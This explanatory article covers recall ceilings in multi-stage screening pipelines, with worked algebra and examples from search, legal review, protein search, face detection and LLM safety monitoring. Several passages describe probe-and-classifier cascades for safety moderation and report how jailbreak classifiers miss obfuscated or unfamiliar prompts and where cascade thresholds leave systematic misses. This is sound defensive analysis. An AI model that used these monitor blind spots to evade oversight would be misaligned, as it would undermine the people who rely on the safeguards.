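# Recall ceilings in multi-stage screening pipelines with cheap first-stage filters

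## What a multi-stage screening pipeline is

A multi-stage screening pipeline finds a small number of wanted items in a large collection by applying a series of tests, fastest first. The first-stage filter (or prefilter) runs on all inputs and discards most of them. A slower, more accurate later stage runs only on what the filter passes. Some pipelines have several later stages. People who build search engines call this arrangement "retrieve and rerank", while in computer vision and machine learning it is usually called a "cascade".

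If the filter drops something the system exists to find, no later stage can correct the mistake, however accurate that stage is. *Reproducing Adaptive Reranking for Reasoning-Intensive IR* (Rathee, Venktesh V and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "bounded recall" problem. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), a survey of search methods, calls the limit a "recall ceiling".

Engineers accept this weakness because the accurate test is too slow to run on everything. In web search, that test is often a neural network such as BERT, a language model that scores how well a passage answers a query. In *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search and Lightweight Dense Vector Reranking*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2020) cite a measurement in which BERT took over three seconds per query to score 1,000 passages on specialised chips, which they call far too slow for real use. At that rate, BERT would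 need more than seven hours per query to score the 8.8 million passages in one of the collections they search. A keyword index picked out the 100 most promising passages in about 42 milliseconds, leaving BERT a list short enough to score.

### Where people screen in stages

The same problem arises outside web search. In legal document review, the parties to a lawsuit must find and hand over their relevant records. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) notes that reading every email of even one person is typically infeasible, so lawyers cut the collection down with search terms or a trained classifier and read what is left. Biologists search databases of many millions of sequences for a protein's evolutionary relatives. According to *GPU-accelerated homology search with MMseqs2* (Kallenborn, Chacon and colleagues, 2025), the algorithm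 that guarantees the best alignment between two sequences is "impractically slow" at that scale, so search programs run a simplified comparison first.

A well-known early example is the face detector in *Rapid Object Detection Using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001), which discards unpromising image regions early and concentrates its computation on regions that look like a face. It ran at 15 frames per second.

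Multi-stage pipelines are also used, more recently, to moderate what language models write. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) points out that a separate safety classifier requires an extra model call. An activation probe, a small classifier that reads the language model's internal activations, needs almost no extra compute because it reuses what the model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes earlier work that puts such a probe before a classifier that needs more compute, and traces the idea back to Viola and Jones. In some of these designs, the first stage can both flag and clear inputs. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), the part of the monitor that needs the least compute classifies the obviously harmful and obviously harmless inputs, and only the uncertain ones go further.

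Staging helps most when the wanted items are rare. *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade* describes face detection and database retrieval as having a highly skewed mix of positive and negative examples. If half of all inputs were worth finding, a filter that kept 90% of them would have to pass at least 45% of the whole collection, so it would save only a modest amount of computation. When one input in 2,000 is worth finding, a good filter can discard nearly everything. HMMER, a widely used protein search program, comes close to that. In a benchmark in *CUDAMPF*, 2.2% of sequences passed its first filter and 0.1% reached the most computationally intensive stage, which took only 7% of the running time. The first filter does little computation per sequence, but it took about 72% of the running time because it had to process every sequence.

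### The vocabulary, with a worked example

A pipeline's targets are the inputs it is meant to find. Prevalence is the share of all inputs that are targets. If a collection of 1,000,000 inputs contains 500 targets, its prevalence is 0.05%.

The first-stage filter scores each input and sends on those whose scores clear a threshold. The share of inputs it sends on is the pass-through rate, called the escalation rate in safety systems. If 50,000 of 1 million inputs clear the threshold, the pass-through rate is 5%. The remaining 950,000 form the discard pile, which no later stage examines. Tredennick, who uses the term "discard pile" for legal review, gives the example of a team that finds 75% of the relevant documents after reading 5% of the collection and never reads the rest.

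Thresholds come in several forms. A search engine often passes on a fixed number of top-scoring documents, commonly between 50 and 1,000 according to *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*. A list of search terms gives only a yes or no, so the only way to loosen it is to choose broader terms.

Recall, which biologists usually call sensitivity, is the share of all targets that a stage or a whole pipeline finds. If the 50,000 inputs that pass the filter include 450 of the 500 targets, the filter has a recall of 90% and has discarded the other 50 targets.

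The false positive rate is the share of non-targets that a test wrongly accepts. The filter has passed 49,550 of the 999,500 non-targets, or just under 5%. That is acceptable for a first stage, which is meant to lose few targets while removing most non-targets, because the later stage can still reject the non-targets that remain. The threshold in HMMER is itself a false positive rate. *Accelerated Profile HMM Searches* (Eddy, 2011) sets the default so that the filter should pass the top-scoring 2% of unrelated sequences.

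Precision is the share of accepted inputs that really are targets. The filter's precision is 450 out of 50,000, a mere 0.9%.

Searchers can easily mistake high precision for high recall. Grossman and Cormack recount an experiment that David Blair and M. E. Maron published in 1985, in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident and kept refining their searches until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. Across 51 topics, 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, but they had found only 20% of all the relevant documents. They could not have learned this from their search results, which did not include the documents they had missed.

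Now add the later stage. Suppose that it finds 90% of the targets it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the non-targets.

- Of the 450 targets that reach it, it finds 405.
- Of the 49,550 non-targets that reach it, it flags about 496.

The whole pipeline flags about 901 inputs, of which 405 are targets, so its precision is about 45%. Its recall is 405 out of 500, or 81%. This is the product of the filter's recall (90%) and the later stage's conditional recall, meaning its recall on the targets that the filter passed on (also 90%). Even a perfect later stage could find only the 450 targets that reached it, so the pipeline's recall ceiling is 90%. *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* (2026) formally proves this kind of limit for recommendation systems.

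In real pipelines, the stages' success rates multiply in the same way and are often lower. *Enrich-Retrieve-Rank* (2026) describes a system that matches a request to one entry in a large registry of software capabilities. Its first stage put the right entry among 15 candidates for about 56% of queries, and its later stage then ranked that entry first about 70% of the time, which gives 39% overall. In legal review, Grossman and Cormack give the example of search terms with 70% recall followed by a reader with 70% recall, which gives 49% overall. In their own 2011 estimates, human reviewers found between 25.2% and 79.9% of the relevant documents, and 59.3% on average, so they do not regard 70% as a harsh guess for the reader.

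A recall figure means little unless you know which part of the pipeline it describes. Grossman and Cormack give the example of a 2013 product-liability case in which a US court concluded that the process had missed "a comparatively modest number of documents". The court's estimate of about 60% recall covered only the search terms, and recall after the remaining stages had to be substantially lower.

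### The same test without the filter

Suppose there were enough money and time to run the later stage on all 1,000,000 inputs. It would find 90% of the 500 targets, or 450. It would also flag 1% of the 999,500 non-targets, or 9,995.

| | Filter, then later stage | Later stage alone |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs the later stage examines | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Targets found | 405 | 450 |
| Targets missed | 95 | 50 |
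| Non-targets wrongly flagged | about 496 | 9,995 |
| Recall | 81% | 90% |
| Precision | about 45% | about 4% |

(The 90% in the last column is the later stage's own recall. That it equals the pipeline's ceiling is an accident of the round numbers.)

The gap in precision may look odd, since the later stage is exactly the same test in both columns. What differs is the mix of inputs that it receives. For a test with recall r and false positive rate f, applied to a set of inputs with prevalence p,

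precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

In the whole collection p is 0.05%, so a 1% error rate on the non-targets produces far more false flags than true ones. Among the inputs that pass the filter, p is 0.9%, eighteen times as high. With r and f unchanged, precision rises from about 4% to about 45%. A human team that must check every flag then has 901 to read instead of 10,445, which can matter as much as the saving in computation.

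### What the comparison assumes

This assumes that the later stage makes errors at the same rates on both sets of inputs. Its standalone recall, which is its recall if it examined every input, must equal its conditional recall, and the 1% error rate must hold for the filtered non-targets as well as for all non-targets. There are good reasons to doubt both assumptions.

Non-targets pass a filter because they resemble targets in some respect, and the same resemblance may cause the later stage to flag them too. In the worst case, all 9,995 non-targets that the later stage would wrongly flag also pass the filter. The pipeline then flags 10,400 inputs, of which 405 are targets, so its precision is 3.9%, slightly below that of the later stage alone. A filter improves precision to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the later stage.

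An early filter sometimes removes false matches that the final stage would have accepted. Some proteins, such as those that sit in cell membranes, have a skewed chemical composition and match one another well without being related. HMMER includes an extra filter step against such matches. In Eddy's benchmark, HMMER could look better at low false positive rates with its filters on than with them off, because that step removed misleading matches that the final scoring failed to correct.

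A later stage's recall can also change with what the filter passes. It may be higher if the targets that pass are the easy ones, or lower if the filter passes a wider set of inputs. Tu and colleagues found a drop of the second kind. On the collection of 8.8 million passages, they passed the top results of a keyword index to a light reranker, which kept the best 100. With 200 passages passed on, those 100 held 67.7% of the relevant passages. With 500 passed on, the figure fell to 64.8%, below the 66.6% that the keyword index reached without a reranker. They explain that the reranker compares meaning and is poor at detecting whether the words match, so it depended on the index to exclude passages with few matching words. The longer list included more of those passages.

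The effect was much larger in the capability registry. *Enrich-Retrieve-Rank* reports that when a language model chose from the entire registry at once, its accuracy dropped from 0.85 to 0.12 as the registry grew. When a filter gave it 15 candidates, its accuracy on lists that contained the right entry dropped only to 0.70. The later stage alone is a poor baseline for such a model, because the model cannot choose reliably from the full set.

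Both of these later stages rank candidates against one another, so every additional candidate competes with the rest. Other later stages, such as face detectors and safety classifiers, typically judge each input by itself, so additional candidates don't affect whether they find a target. A filter placed before such a stage may remove targets that the stage would have found, but it cannot help the stage find more.

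The first-stage filter therefore saves work but lowers recall, though it usually improves precision. The loss of recall varies widely. Eddy ran HMMER with its filters on and off and measured only a slight loss of sensitivity, while in the capability registry the first stage lost the right entry for about 44% of queries.

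## Working out the most a pipeline can find

Let T be the set of targets, P the set of inputs that the first-stage filter passes on, and F the set of inputs that the pipeline finally flags. The later stage can only choose from P, so every input in F is also in P. The targets in F are therefore a subset of the targets in P, and a subset cannot be larger than the set that contains it:

|F ∩ T| ≤ |P ∩ T|

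(The bars count members, and ∩ means "in both sets".) Dividing both sides by |T|, the total number of targets, gives the pipeline's recall on the left and the filter's on the right, so the pipeline's recall cannot exceed the filter's. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) gives the same proof for systems that search a user's old conversations for facts relevant to a new question.

The proof holds for any later stage, however accurate. It assumes only that every input to the later stage has passed the filter. A later stage that flags every target in P reaches the limit.

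### Why the later stage's own recall is not enough

What a pipeline actually finds is the product from the worked example:

R = r₁ × c

where r₁ is the filter's recall and c is the later stage's conditional recall, |F ∩ T| / |P ∩ T|. This is always true, because c is defined to make it true.

Engineers rarely know c. They usually test the later stage on labelled examples that never went through the filter, which gives its standalone recall, r₂. This measures recall on all targets, whereas c measures it only on those that pass the filter. In the earlier example, the filter passes 450 of 500 targets, and the later stage would miss 50 of the 500 if it examined them all, so r₂ is 90%. The value of c depends on which 50 it would miss. If they are the same 50 that the filter drops, the later stage finds every target it receives and c is 100%. If all 50 pass the filter, the later stage finds 400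 of the 450 it receives and c is 89%.

### Bounds when only the standalone recalls are known

Suppose that the later stage judges each input by itself, so that its decision about an input is the same with or without the filter. The pipeline then misses a target whenever either stage would miss it. It misses fewest when one stage's misses all lie within the other's, and most when the stages have no misses in common. This gives

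max(0, r₁ + r₂ − 1) ≤ R ≤ min(r₁, r₂)

If the misses are independent, meaning that a target the filter drops is no more and no less likely than any other to fool the later stage, R is r₁ × r₂. For two stages with 90% recall and 500 targets, the possibilities are:

| Misses in common | Targets missed in total | Conditional recall | Pipeline recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 5 (independent) | 95 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
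| None | 100 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

When the stages are accurate, the product is close to the worst case. It exceeds the lower bound by only (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂), which here is 0.01. With weaker stages, the product is farther from both bounds. In Grossman and Cormack's example, search terms and a reader each have 70% recall, so the product is 49% and the bounds are 40% and 70%.

I expect most pairs of stages to have a somewhat higher combined recall than the product of their separate recalls, because both will tend to miss the same obscure or badly garbled targets. This is a guess about typical inputs and doesn't follow from the algebra.

 

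The upper bound also depends on the later stage judging inputs one at a time. The language model in the capability registry instead compares candidates with one another, and it did far better on a short list than on the full registry. That pipeline's recall therefore exceeded r₂, but it could not exceed the first stage's recall.

### Which stage is the binding limit

If the later stage judges each input on its own, adding a filter lowers recall by r₂ − R, the share of all targets that the filter drops and the later stage would have found. This loss lies between max(0, r₂ − r₁) and min(r₂, 1 − r₁), and equals r₂(1 − r₁) if misses are independent. With independent misses, the loss in the running example is 9%, or 45 targets, because the later stage would have missed five of the 50 that the filter drops.

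When the filter's recall (r₁) is below the later stage's (r₂), some loss is certain, and the filter limits the pipeline more than the later stage does. For example, if the filter has 60% recall, the later stage has 95%, and their misses are independent, the pipeline finds 57% of relevant items. A perfect later stage would raise that to 60%, while a perfect filter would raise it to 95%. If the two recall figures were swapped, the pipeline would still find 57%, but a perfect filter would raise that only to 60%, while a perfect later stage would raise it to 95%.

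*LUCid* gives a clear example of a weak later stage. Its queries depend on details, such as the user's age, that the user mentioned in passing in a conversation about another subject. Okite and colleagues gave several rerankers 30 conversations that always included the relevant ones, so the recall ceiling was 100%. The best reranker's recall in its top 10 was 58%. On the hardest queries, which have one relevant conversation each, it was 35%, compared with 33% for picking 10 of the 30 at random. One language model scored only 8%, far below chance, because the rerankers rank conversations on the query's topic higher, and the benchmark's irrelevant conversations were chosen to match that topic.

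The first stage did no better on those queries. When a standard search picked 10 conversations out of 200, it included the relevant one for 0.8% of the queries. The pipeline's recall is the product of the two stages' recall, so improving only one stage achieves little when both are that low.

### Letting the filter flag as well as clear

So far the filter has only been able to discard an input or pass it on. A two-threshold cascade adds a third option. With a lower threshold a and an upper threshold b, it treats an input with filter score s as follows:

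- if s ≤ a, it clears the input;
- if s ≥ b, it flags the input without consulting the later stage;
- if s is between a and b, it defers to the later stage.

*Physical Representation-based Predicate Optimization for a Visual Analytics Database* (2018) uses this rule to search images, with a separate pair of thresholds for each model in the sequence. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* uses it with an activation probe and a language model.

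Let u be the share of targets that score above a, h the share that score at least b, and m the later stage's recall on the targets deferred to it. Then

R = h + (u − h) × m

Since m cannot exceed 1, R cannot exceed u. The same limit follows from the fact that every flagged input scored above a, so the flagged targets are a subset of the targets that scored above a.

Within that limit, the cascade can find more targets than the later stage alone. It gains the high-scoring targets that the later stage would have missed, but loses the low-scoring ones that the later stage would have found. With the current filter settings, u is 90%, so the cascade can at best equal a later stage with 90% recall. It can beat that stage only if the lower threshold is reduced.

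Suppose the lower threshold is reduced until 490 of the 500 targets clear it, and 200 of those also clear the upper threshold. The cascade flags these 200 without sending them to the later stage. If misses are independent, the later stage finds 90% of the other 290, or 261. The total is 461, against 450 for the later stage alone. The cascade gains 20 targets above the upper threshold that the later stage would have missed, but loses nine below the lower threshold that it would have found.

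The upper threshold has to be strict because nothing checks what it flags. A first stage that only escalates can be less strict. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that their first stage can tolerate a higher false positive rate because the system does not refuse an exchange just because it was escalated.

There is some evidence that the gain occurs in practice. In the Gemini experiments, a cascade that deferred 8% of inputs to a language model had a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, but the error bars were wide and most overlapped. The error rate was also a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, so a lower error rate does not necessarily mean higher recall. The paper also claims a lower miss rate, but the plot it cites shows the weighted error.

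When targets are rare, a screening pipeline needs an objective that weights a missed target far more heavily than a false flag. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) sets up the general problem as minimising a cascade's misclassifications while calling the second model on at most a fixed share of inputs. At a prevalence of 0.05%, a cascade that cleared every input would misclassify only 0.05% of them but find no targets.

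### Combining the two scores

Under the two-threshold rule, either the filter or the later stage decides each input. The alternative is to average the two stages' scores for inputs that pass the filter. Suppose both stages score inputs on a scale where positive means "probably a target". A target that gets +3 from the filter and −1 from the later stage averages +1, so the pipeline flags it, although the later stage alone would have rejected it. A non-target that gets −2 from the filter and +1 from the later stage averages −0.5, so the pipeline rejects it.

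The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* works along these lines. Its first stage is a probe, and its second combines the probe with a separate classifier. The method is also used outside safety. *Synthetic Data and Hierarchical Object Detection in Overhead Imagery* (2021) describes a detector that finds a broad class of object and a classifier that picks out a narrower one. Merging their confidences into one score, based on how common non-targets were at each pair of values, worked better than setting a separate threshold for each.

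Averaging the two stages' scores helps because errors the stages don't share partly cancel. The running example shows how large the effect could be under two favourable assumptions: each stage's scores follow bell curves of equal width for targets and non-targets, and the two stages' errors are independent. Lowering the filter's threshold until 98% of targets pass then raises the share of non-targets that pass from 5% to about 19%. The final threshold for the averaged score is the level that 1% of all non-targets would exceed.

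| Rule | Inputs the later stage examines | Targets found | Non-targets wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later stage alone | 1,000,000 | 450 | 9,995 |
| Filter, then later stage | about 192,000 | 441 | about 1,900 |
| Two thresholds | about 191,000 | 461 | about 2,600 |
| Averaged scores | about 192,000 | about 487 | about 9,200 |

The last two rules both find more targets than the later stage alone and wrongly flag fewer non-targets. Neither can find more than 490, because the ten targets that the filter clears never get a second score. If both tests ran on every input, the averaged score would find about 495 targets. Real gains will usually be smaller than these, because two tests of the same thing tend to share some of their errors.

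The two designs call for different filters. When the later stage alone makes the final decision, the ideal filter drops only targets that the later stage would have missed anyway. Averaging the stages' scores works better when the stages make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues report that their probes seem to pick up signals that complement those of the separate classifiers. This is a reason to combine the scores, but it also means that a probe used only as a gate may drop targets the classifier would have caught.

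### The same limit in ranked search

A search engine returns an ordered list, so its recall ceiling depends on the list's length. Suppose the first stage passes on its top k documents and the reranker returns the best m of them. The m documents are a subset of the k, so recall in the final list cannot exceed recall in the top k. *Guiding Retrieval using LLM-based Listwise Rankers* (Rathee et al., 2025) calls this bounded recall problem the central limitation of cascading.

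The choice of k can move the ceiling a long way. *OBLIQ-IR* (2026) measures it for one search model on four tasks:

| Task | Relevant documents in the top 100 | In the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 41% | 87% |
| Writing | 44% | 75% |
| Twitter | 34% | 63% |
| Congress | 31% | 51% |

A reranker given only the top 100 documents cannot recover the 59% of relevant documents missing from the Math list. A higher ceiling also does not ensure a better result. Of the four tasks, Writing had the highest ceiling at 100 documents and Congress the lowest, but one reranking method raised the quality score on Congress from 0.187 to 0.281 and lowered it on Writing from 0.211 to 0.080.

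These percentages are averages, and the ceiling for a single query may be zero. Rathee and colleagues give the example of a question about why insects are attracted to light. A keyword index retrieved none of the relevant documents, so a reranker restricted to its results could not find any.

Sometimes the reranker receives only part of the list. In *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking*, the first stage retrieved 100 products for each user, but the language models received only the top 30, and the other 70 followed in their original order. On a set of beauty products, the top 100 included the right product for 8.2% of users, but the top 30 included it for only 3.2%, so a language model could rank the right product first for at most 3.2% of users.

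Some search systems avoid the limit by using the reranker's early results to fetch similar documents that the first stage never returned, so the proof's premise no longer holds. *Adaptive Retrieval for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats reranking as a way to improve precision and this extra fetching as a way to improve recall. These systems still have a ceiling, but P must include everything that reaches the reranker by any route.

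### Precision and rank-weighted scores

The recall ceiling doesn't limit precision when a pipeline can flag any number of inputs. If 450 of 500 targets reach a perfect later stage, it will flag only those 450, for a precision of 100%. The ceiling can limit precision when the pipeline must return a fixed number of results. If only four relevant documents reach a reranker that must return ten, its precision cannot exceed 40%.

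Search engineers often prefer scores that give more credit for placing relevant items near the top. In NDCG, a common one, a relevant item at rank i earns 1/log₂(i + 1), and the total is divided by what a perfect ranking of all the relevant items would earn. *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* proves a ceiling for every such score, provided that credit never increases down the list. Under that condition, moving a relevant item up never lowers the score, so the ceiling is the score of a ranking that places all the relevant items the reranker received at the top.

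*TRIAD* (2026) computes this ceiling for a search benchmark. It takes the first stage's top 30 results, moves the relevant ones to the front, leaves ranks 31 to 1,000 unchanged, and scores the resulting list. Anyone with labelled data can do the same without running a reranker.

If each query has only one relevant item, a reranker's average NDCG cannot exceed the share of queries whose first-stage list contains that item. In a film and television dataset where the top 100 included the right item for 2.95% of users, no reranker of those lists could achieve an average NDCG above 0.0295.

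When several documents are relevant, the ceiling on NDCG can be much higher than the ceiling on recall. Suppose that ten documents are relevant and four reach the reranker. Recall cannot exceed 40%, but placing those four at the top gives an NDCG of 0.56 over the first ten ranks. If 20 are relevant and ten reach the reranker, it can fill the first ten ranks with them and score 1.0, even though the filter has discarded half of the relevant documents. NDCG over a short list is therefore a poor check on the filter for a team that needs to find every relevant document.

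Adding the right item to every candidate list in a test can also hide the ceiling. The score then measures how well the later stage does when the first stage has succeeded, much as conditional recall does. In the recommendation experiments, a small language model had an NDCG of 0.086 on beauty products when the lists always included the right item, but 0.0065 on the first stage's actual lists. Across three sets of products, the drop was 92% to 95%.

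The low ceiling only partly explains the rerankers' low scores. The paper divides each reranker's NDCG by the ceiling for the items it received, and on beauty products no reranker reached 16% of its ceiling. This estimate is uncertain for the language models, because only about 16 of the 500 users had the right product in their top 30. Still, it suggests that those pipelines had a poor first stage and a later stage that made little use of the items it received.

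## Choosing a first-stage filter and finding what it systematically misses

Anyone choosing a first-stage filter needs to know which kinds of target it drops as well as what it costs to run. Five kinds of filter are common.

| Filter | What it checks | Running cost | Targets it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Whether certain words or phrases occur | Almost none | Paraphrases, misspellings, other languages |
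| Term-matching search | How many of the query's words occur, with more weight for rare ones | Very low, given an index | Synonyms |
| Single-vector embedding | How close the input's vector is to the query's | One run of a neural network per document, in advance, then a fast comparison | Unfamiliar subjects, some combinations of documents |
| Small classifier | Patterns learned from labelled examples | Cents to dollars per million inputs | Kinds of target absent from its training examples |
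| Activation probe | Patterns in the activations of a language model that is already running | Almost none | Kinds of target absent from its training examples |

A single-vector embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers, called a vector, and gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. It can therefore match "glasses" with "spectacles", which a search for shared words cannot. But the similarities it detects depend on its training data. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* describes a comparison of ten search methods on 18 collections. Embedding models beat BM25, the standard term-matching formula, on subjects like those in their training data but did worse on unfamiliar ones.

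Both kinds of search can miss a relevant document that does not resemble the query. Kim and colleagues give the example of someone who asks whether the water that collects under a plant pot is fit to reuse. The document that answers this explains why reusing runoff is harmful, but it may have little in common with the question, so a similarity-based search ranks it low.

Classifiers and probes depend on their training examples in the same way. The Gemini probes, for instance, made more errors on long inputs after training on short ones.

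A more expensive filter does not always miss fewer targets. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, compared classifiers that detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model produce harmful content. A set of decision trees that uses word frequencies cost $2.77 per million prompts, and a language model with two billion parameters cost $13.54. (They timed one prompt at a time. Graphics processors usually handle many at once, so the language model would probably cost less in practice.) The recall of each depended heavily on the kind of prompt:

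| Test prompts | Decision trees | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| From the same sources as the training prompts | 95.9% | 97.1% |
| With swapped letters and invisible characters | 94.2% | 55.7% |
| From sources absent from training | 26.0% | 66.5% |

A filter's misses do less harm if the later stage would have missed the same targets anyway. On familiar prompts, a still simpler word-based classifier and a small neural network shared 23% of their errors. Each was wrong on only about 4% of prompts, so they would have shared 2% to 4% of their errors if those errors were independent, depending on how one counts the share. The overlap is far larger than chance predicts, although Majhi and colleagues conclude that the two fail on different inputs. These figures include false alarms, however, not just misses.

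### Near-threshold and systematic misses

A near-threshold miss is a target that scores just below the filter's threshold, so lowering the threshold slightly recovers it. A systematic miss is a target of a type that the filter scores low because of how the filter works.

One can tell them apart by lowering the threshold until the missed target passes and counting the other inputs that pass with it. If 30 of the 50 targets that the filter misses in the running example score just below the threshold, raising the pass-through rate from 5% to 8% might recover all 30. If the other 20 score no higher than ordinary non-targets, recovering half of them means passing about half of the collection.

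Majhi and colleagues provide a real case. In their pipeline, the decision trees clear a prompt that scores below 0.35, block one that scores above 0.65 and send the rest to a small neural network. They tested it on 3,196 jailbreaks from sources absent from the trees' training data. Without the neural network, the pipeline missed 2,307 of them, or 72%. Sending on the uncertain prompts recovered 397, which still left 1,910, or 60%. (The paper describes all 2,307 as too confidently cleared to reach the network, but in that case the network could not have recovered any.)

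Widening the uncertain range from 0.05 to 0.15 on either side of 0.5 raised recall from roughly 31%, as implied by the reported scores, to 40%. Most of the remaining misses were systematic. The trees give almost no weight to words that did not occur in their training data, so they score a jailbreak in unfamiliar words much like a harmless prompt.

### Why a single vector limits what a search can return

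Embedding models also have a geometric weakness. A search engine that uses them scores each document by how closely its vector's direction matches the query's, then returns the k highest-scoring documents. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of different sets of k documents the search engine can return depends on the vectors' dimension, which is how many numbers each vector contains.

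The problem already appears in two dimensions, with four documents, A, B, C and D, placed in that order around a circle. A query is another point on the circle, and the search returns the two documents nearest to it. These are always neighbours, so no query can return the pair A and C or the pair B and D. A third dimension solves this case, because four points can be spaced evenly on a sphere so that every pair is adjacent.

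The general result concerns a collection of n documents and vectors of length 1 with dimension d. Scores then run from −1 to 1. Suppose that for every possible set of k documents, some query scores all k at least 2γ higher than every other document. Then

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents.

To prove it, take two different sets, S and T. Some document i is in S but not T, and some document j is in T but not S. The query for S must score i at least 2γ above j, and the query for T must score j at least 2γ above i, so the two query vectors must be at least 2γ apart.

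Balls of radius γ around the query vectors do not overlap, and they all fit inside one large ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in d dimensions is proportional to the radius to the power d, so the large ball has room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)ᵈ small ones. Every set of k documents needs its own small ball, which gives the formula.

Weller and colleagues regard γ = 0.1 as roughly typical of real models. Each extra dimension then multiplies the possible number of sets by at most 11. The smallest dimensions that the formula allows are:

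| Documents in the collection | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 33 | 233 | 1,354 |
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 100 million | 16 | 71 | 617 | 5,217 |
| 10 billion | 19 | 90 | 809 | 7,137 |

Web-scale search engines mostly use fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest embeddings in research have around 4,096.

This result depends on the required gap between scores. Without it, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to return any k documents from a collection of any size. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) sets out a construction from 1985 that does this. Each document gets its own number t and the vector (1, t, t², …, t²ᵏ). A query vector holds the coefficients of a polynomial, and a document's score is the value of that polynomial at t. A polynomial of degree 2k can change sign 2k times, so it can be positive at any k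 chosen documents and negative at all the others. Five dimensions would be enough to return any pair of documents. But Weller and colleagues point out that the construction in general needs infinite precision, so no real search engine could use it.

The formula gives only a minimum, and real requirements are higher. Weller and colleagues removed language from the problem and let an optimiser place the vectors anywhere to return every pair of documents correctly. For 100 documents, the formula requires four dimensions, but the optimiser needed more than 18. Extrapolating very far from tests with up to 45 dimensions, they estimate that 4,096 dimensions could handle all pairs among about 250 million documents.

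### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues then built a test in ordinary language, called LIMIT. Each document lists what one person likes, and each query asks who likes a particular thing, such as apples. Exactly two documents answer each query. They chose 46 documents, which form 1,035 pairs, and made nearly every pair the answer to one of 1,000 queries. Another 49,954 documents answer none of the queries.

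| Search method | Recall in the top 2 | Recall in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (term matching) | 85.7% | 93.6% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (many vectors per document) | 23.1% | 54.8% |
| Promptriever (one vector, as are all below) | 3.0% | 18.9% |
| GritLM | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| Gemini Embeddings | 1.6% | 10.0% |
| E5-Mistral | 1.3% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Snowflake Arctic | 0.4% | 3.3% |

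A pipeline that used the best of these single-vector models to pick 100 documents would have a recall ceiling of 18.9%. Passing more documents raises the ceiling, but the later stage then has to process many more of them. In a version with only the 46 relevant documents, 20 documents are 43% of the collection, yet Qwen3's top 20 held on average only 73.8% of the documents relevant to each query. A language model that received all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries at once answered every query correctly, so a strong later stage can do the task easily.

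BM25 does well because it effectively has one dimension for every word in its vocabulary, and because the queries repeat words from the documents. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the 46 documents with synonyms, BM25's recall fell by more than 89% and Qwen3's by 38.9%. BM25 then did worse than most of the single-vector models.

The dimension limit does not by itself explain the low scores on LIMIT. The optimiser could represent all pairs of the 46 documents with 12 dimensions, while most of the models in the table have thousands. Fine-tuning one embedding model on similar queries raised its recall in the top 100 to no more than 11.2%. Fine-tuning it on the test queries raised recall to 100%, even with 32 dimensions. Suitable vectors therefore exist, but the model did not learn a general way to produce them.

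*Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) supports this reading. It compares trained embedding models with vectors optimised directly for each task, and finds that the models fall well short of what the geometry allows. Fine-tuning usually improved results on the training queries but not on new ones. A fine-tuned model with many vectors per document, however, nearly solved LIMIT.

New theoretical work also supports using several vectors. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Garg and Shiragur, 2026) constructs collections for which a single-vector embedding must grow exponentially in size, while a multi-vector embedding needs to grow only polynomially. On a benchmark based on these collections, fine-tuning helped single-vector models only marginally but helped multi-vector models substantially.

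LIMIT is much harder than most search tasks because its queries combine the same few documents in many ways. On a measure of how much the answers to different queries overlap, it scores 28, while four other test collections score below 0.6. The problem also matters less for a pipeline that always screens for the same kind of target, because it has in effect a single query and does not need to return many different combinations of documents. But ordinary benchmarks are a poor guide to whether a model has this weakness. Of the six single-vector models, Qwen3 had the highest score on a standard search benchmark and the second-lowest on LIMIT.

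### A keyword filter for training data

Keyword lists are still useful when the collection is very large. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used one to remove text related to biological threats from a language model's training data. They wanted to release the model openly, and reasoned that users would find it harder to extract dangerous knowledge if the model had never learned it.

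In this pipeline, the targets are the documents to remove. The first stage is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from 15,231 scientific papers on subjects relevant to biological weapons. A document with two or more of these terms goes to a small classifier, which decides whether to remove it. All other documents go straight into the training data, so any target the blocklist misses stays there.

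The team trained each model on about 410 million web documents in the main phase and 89 million documents, which included more scientific text, in a final phase. The blocklist escalated 8.42% of the main-phase documents and 9.36% of the final-phase documents to the classifier. In tests on labelled documents, the blocklist had a recall of about 98% and a precision of 44% to 58%. The classifier removed roughly half of the final-phase documents it received, or 4.96% of all documents in that phase.

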